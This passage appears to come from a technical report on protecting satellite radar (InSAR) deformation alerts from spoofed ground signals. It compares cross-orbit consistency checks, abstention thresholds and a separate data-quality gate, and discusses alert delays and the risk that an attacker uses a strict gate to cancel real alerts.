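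In a second design, the system abstains when the measurements disagree. Software predicts the second measurement from the first, divides the mismatch by its expected error and withholds the network's answer if the result exceeds a threshold. The expected error has to include noise and any other differences that arise without spoofing. If it included only the 2 mm of noise from the worked example, the 1.3 cm that NISAR showed near Las Vegas would count as more than six standard errors.

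The third design leaves the network unchanged and puts a separate gate between its output and the alert. The gate can be a short rule that people can inspect, and studying the network gives an attacker no advantage against it. OPERA's maps come with a data-quality gate, a mask that removes water and pixels with a temporal coherence below 0.6 or a phase similarity below 0.5. The project used this mask in its validation, so it is the best-tested part of any of these designs. However, the mask checks only whether the radar data are consistent with one another, so a steady false point could pass with high scores.

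Nobody appears to have tested any of the three designs with a false ground signal. A first test could take data from the reflector experiments, in which both views show real movement, and remove the movement from one view.

Holding an alert until a second measurement confirms it also causes delay, up to six days for the next Sentinel-1 pass with the same viewing geometry and twelve for NISAR. That delay may be acceptable for slow subsidence but not for a volcano. An operator could issue the alert at once, mark it as unconfirmed and update it when the second measurement arrives. If no second measurement exists, the alert should stay marked as unconfirmed.

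A strict gate would give an attacker a new way to hide real movement. If an alert requires both orbits to agree, falsifying the data from one is enough to cancel it, as in the fourth row of the subsidence table. Disagreement should therefore lead to human review or a third measurement, and should never cancel the alert. This takes staff time, especially where sensors that have not been tampered with often disagree.

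Some false movements would pass every satellite check. If someone slowly lowers a two-headed reflector like those in Graz, every radar that receives a strong enough echo from it will give consistent measurements, because the reflector really does move. A survey of the ground beneath, as at Wassenaar, is needed to show that only the reflector has moved.
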